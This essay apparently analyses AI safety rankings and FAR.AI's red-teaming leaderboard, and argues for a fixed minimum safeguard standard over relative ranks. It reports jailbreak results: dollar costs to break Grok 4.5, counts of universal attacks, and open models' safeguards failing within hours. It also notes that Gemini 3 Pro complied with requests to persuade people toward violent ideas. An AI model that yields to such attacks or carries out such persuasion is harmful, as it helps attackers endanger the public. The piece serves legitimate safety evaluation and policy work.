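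No Google model was in F5 Labs' top ten, and on Gray Swan's tracker, Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards still broke more often than GPT-6.2 Astra's. Because these tests differ from FAR.AI's, they cannot show how much Google improved after July, but Google had not caught up with OpenAI.

Google had earlier fixed a safety problem and then let it return. In 2025 FAR.AI found that many models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas, including violent ones. After it told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all three had models that did this much less often, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. But Google's next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, complied with almost every such request. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reported that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35% of requests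 on the same topics, and the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models with less than 10%.

Google probably did not relapse out of discouragement, since it was near the top of the company rankings and had already shown that it could fix the problem. More likely, nobody at Google had made passing this test a condition of releasing the next model.

### Why a developer stays at the bottom

At least six things could explain a low place, and each predicts a different pattern.

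| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Best example |
|---|---|---|
| Discouragement | The company tries, ranks low, and then does less | xAI, in part |
| Never having tried | Low grades from the start, with no framework and no survey answers | DeepSeek |
| Indifference to the ranking | The company improves where customers or regulators care, and ignores the index | xAI |
| Disclosure norms and regulation in China | Chinese companies publish little but do better on tests of their models | Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud |
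| New law | Companies improve whatever the law requires, whatever their rank | Meta's and xAI's frameworks |
| Changes in scoring | Many companies' grades move together | The lower grades in July 2026 |

Changes in scoring probably explain much of the fall in 2026. Between December and July, xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek all got lower grades for risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Four companies are unlikely to have become worse at all three in the same few months. The change of panel is a more likely cause, since the indicators in those domains had stayed the same. Newer models with less detailed documentation could also have lowered several grades at once.

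The four companies' scores fell by 0.36 points on average. xAI's and DeepSeek's scores fell somewhat further, so part of their decline may need another explanation. Meta's rise of 0.22 is more impressive given the average fall.

Chinese norms partly explain the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Both earned a C- for current harms, better than Meta's D- and xAI's F, but failed on risk assessment. One would expect such grades from companies that work on how their models behave but publish little about how they test for danger. The Institute attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to their regulatory environment. That environment does not excuse the missing frameworks, because a safety plan that outsiders cannot read gives them no assurance. The explanation fits DeepSeek less well, because it earned a D- for current harms.

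DeepSeek looks more like a company that never tried to rank well. It ignored both surveys and had no framework in either edition, though its overall grade rose to a D before falling back to an F. If it never tried, its low grades cannot have made it give up. However, the public record would look the same if DeepSeek were doing safety work in secret.

xAI comes closest to fitting discouragement, because it made an effort in 2025 and cooperated less in 2026. The timing is awkward for the last-place claim, though. xAI was fourth of eight in December, so it stopped answering after its best result relative to the other low-ranked companies. It then updated its framework and released a model that did well against F5 Labs' attacks. Indifference to the index fits this combination better, since xAI skipped the voluntary survey but kept working on things that regulators and customers could check.

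New laws would explain why xAI and Meta both revised their frameworks in the same period, even though one was falling in the index and the other was rising. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, blamed a lack of regulation when the December 2025 grades came out. Mistral's later grades will be a useful test, because the Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the European Commission could enforce its rules for general-purpose AI. If legal pressure matters more than rank, Mistral's F for safety frameworks should be among the first of its grades to rise.

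### A pass mark instead of a place

FAR.AI published a fixed minimum standard, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, with its leaderboard. It requires developers to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that common attacks cannot reliably get their models to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only protections that other developers already use in their products. A model that fails therefore lacks protection that its competitors have shown to be practical, though a model that passes may still be unsafe.

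A minimum safety score can give a developer that is far behind a better reason to invest in safety than its rank does. Suppose a developer scores 40 out of 100 on safety, its nearest rival scores 70, the minimum is 50, and each extra point costs $1 million. Spending $10 million would leave the developer in last place but bring it up to the minimum. If meeting the minimum wins it a contract worth $15 million in profit, it gains $5 million overall. Moving up a place would cost more than $30 million, and the rival could cancel the gain by improving as well.

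In the same example, if the minimum were set at 80, the developer would do nothing, because it would have to spend $40 million to win a $15 million contract. It would also have little reason to try if the test were unpredictable. If spending $10 million to reach the original minimum gave it only a 60% chance of passing, the contract would be worth $9 million on average, less than the cost. The original minimum also gives a rival already at 70 no reward for reaching 90, so a ranking may still be useful above the minimum.

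A minimum also suits this kind of danger because a person refused by one model can try another. Among the four models FAR.AI tested, Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break, at an overall estimate of $58, or $24 for cyberattacks alone. If Anthropic made its safeguards twice as expensive to break, it might earn more praise, but an attacker could still break Grok for the same amount as before. Fixing Grok alone would raise the lowest overall estimate to $278, and fixing Gemini as well would raise it to more than $14,000. The public therefore gains most when the lowest-ranked developers improve, although they are the ones a ranking is supposed to motivate least.

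Another argument for a fixed target is that strong safeguards can take a long time to build. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of repeated improvement. A developer's rank can change several times in a year because of its rivals' releases, while a fixed minimum gives its staff the same goal throughout. However, FAR.AI plans to raise its standard as attacks and defences develop. Since the standard draws on what competitors have already achieved, a developer that improves slowly could still end up trying to keep up with its rivals. Announcing each increase a year or more in advance would help.

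A fixed standard is effective only if failing it has consequences. The AI Safety Index also grades against an absolute standard, but DeepSeek did not even fill in its survey for the chance of a passing grade. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could make meeting the minimum standard a condition of public contracts. That would matter more to xAI, which sells to the American military, than to a company with no government customers.

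A single pass mark may also be too far off to motivate the weakest developers. Of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks, 448 were universal against Grok 4.5. If xAI cut that number to 50, the model would be much improved but would still fail. Separate passes for each area would reward progress sooner. In the biological threats area, ten of the expert's attacks were universal against the older Grok 4.3 and none were against Grok 4.5. The newer model was no better in the other four areas. Gleave said developers had concentrated on biology first, partly because their voluntary commitments did. So xAI seems able to meet a demanding standard in an area it decides to work on.

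The minimum is hardest to apply to most of the companies at the bottom of the AI Safety Index because they release models that anyone can download. A user who privately runs a model from Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral can leave out any filter the developer recommends. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models did worst on Gray Swan's tracker. Gleave said FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to get past an open model's safeguards. FAR.AI left these models out of its first leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them. One possible standard would require developers to remove the most dangerous material from the training data, because that protection remains after the model is downloaded. Few developers have been willing to do this, since it means changing the most expensive stage of training.
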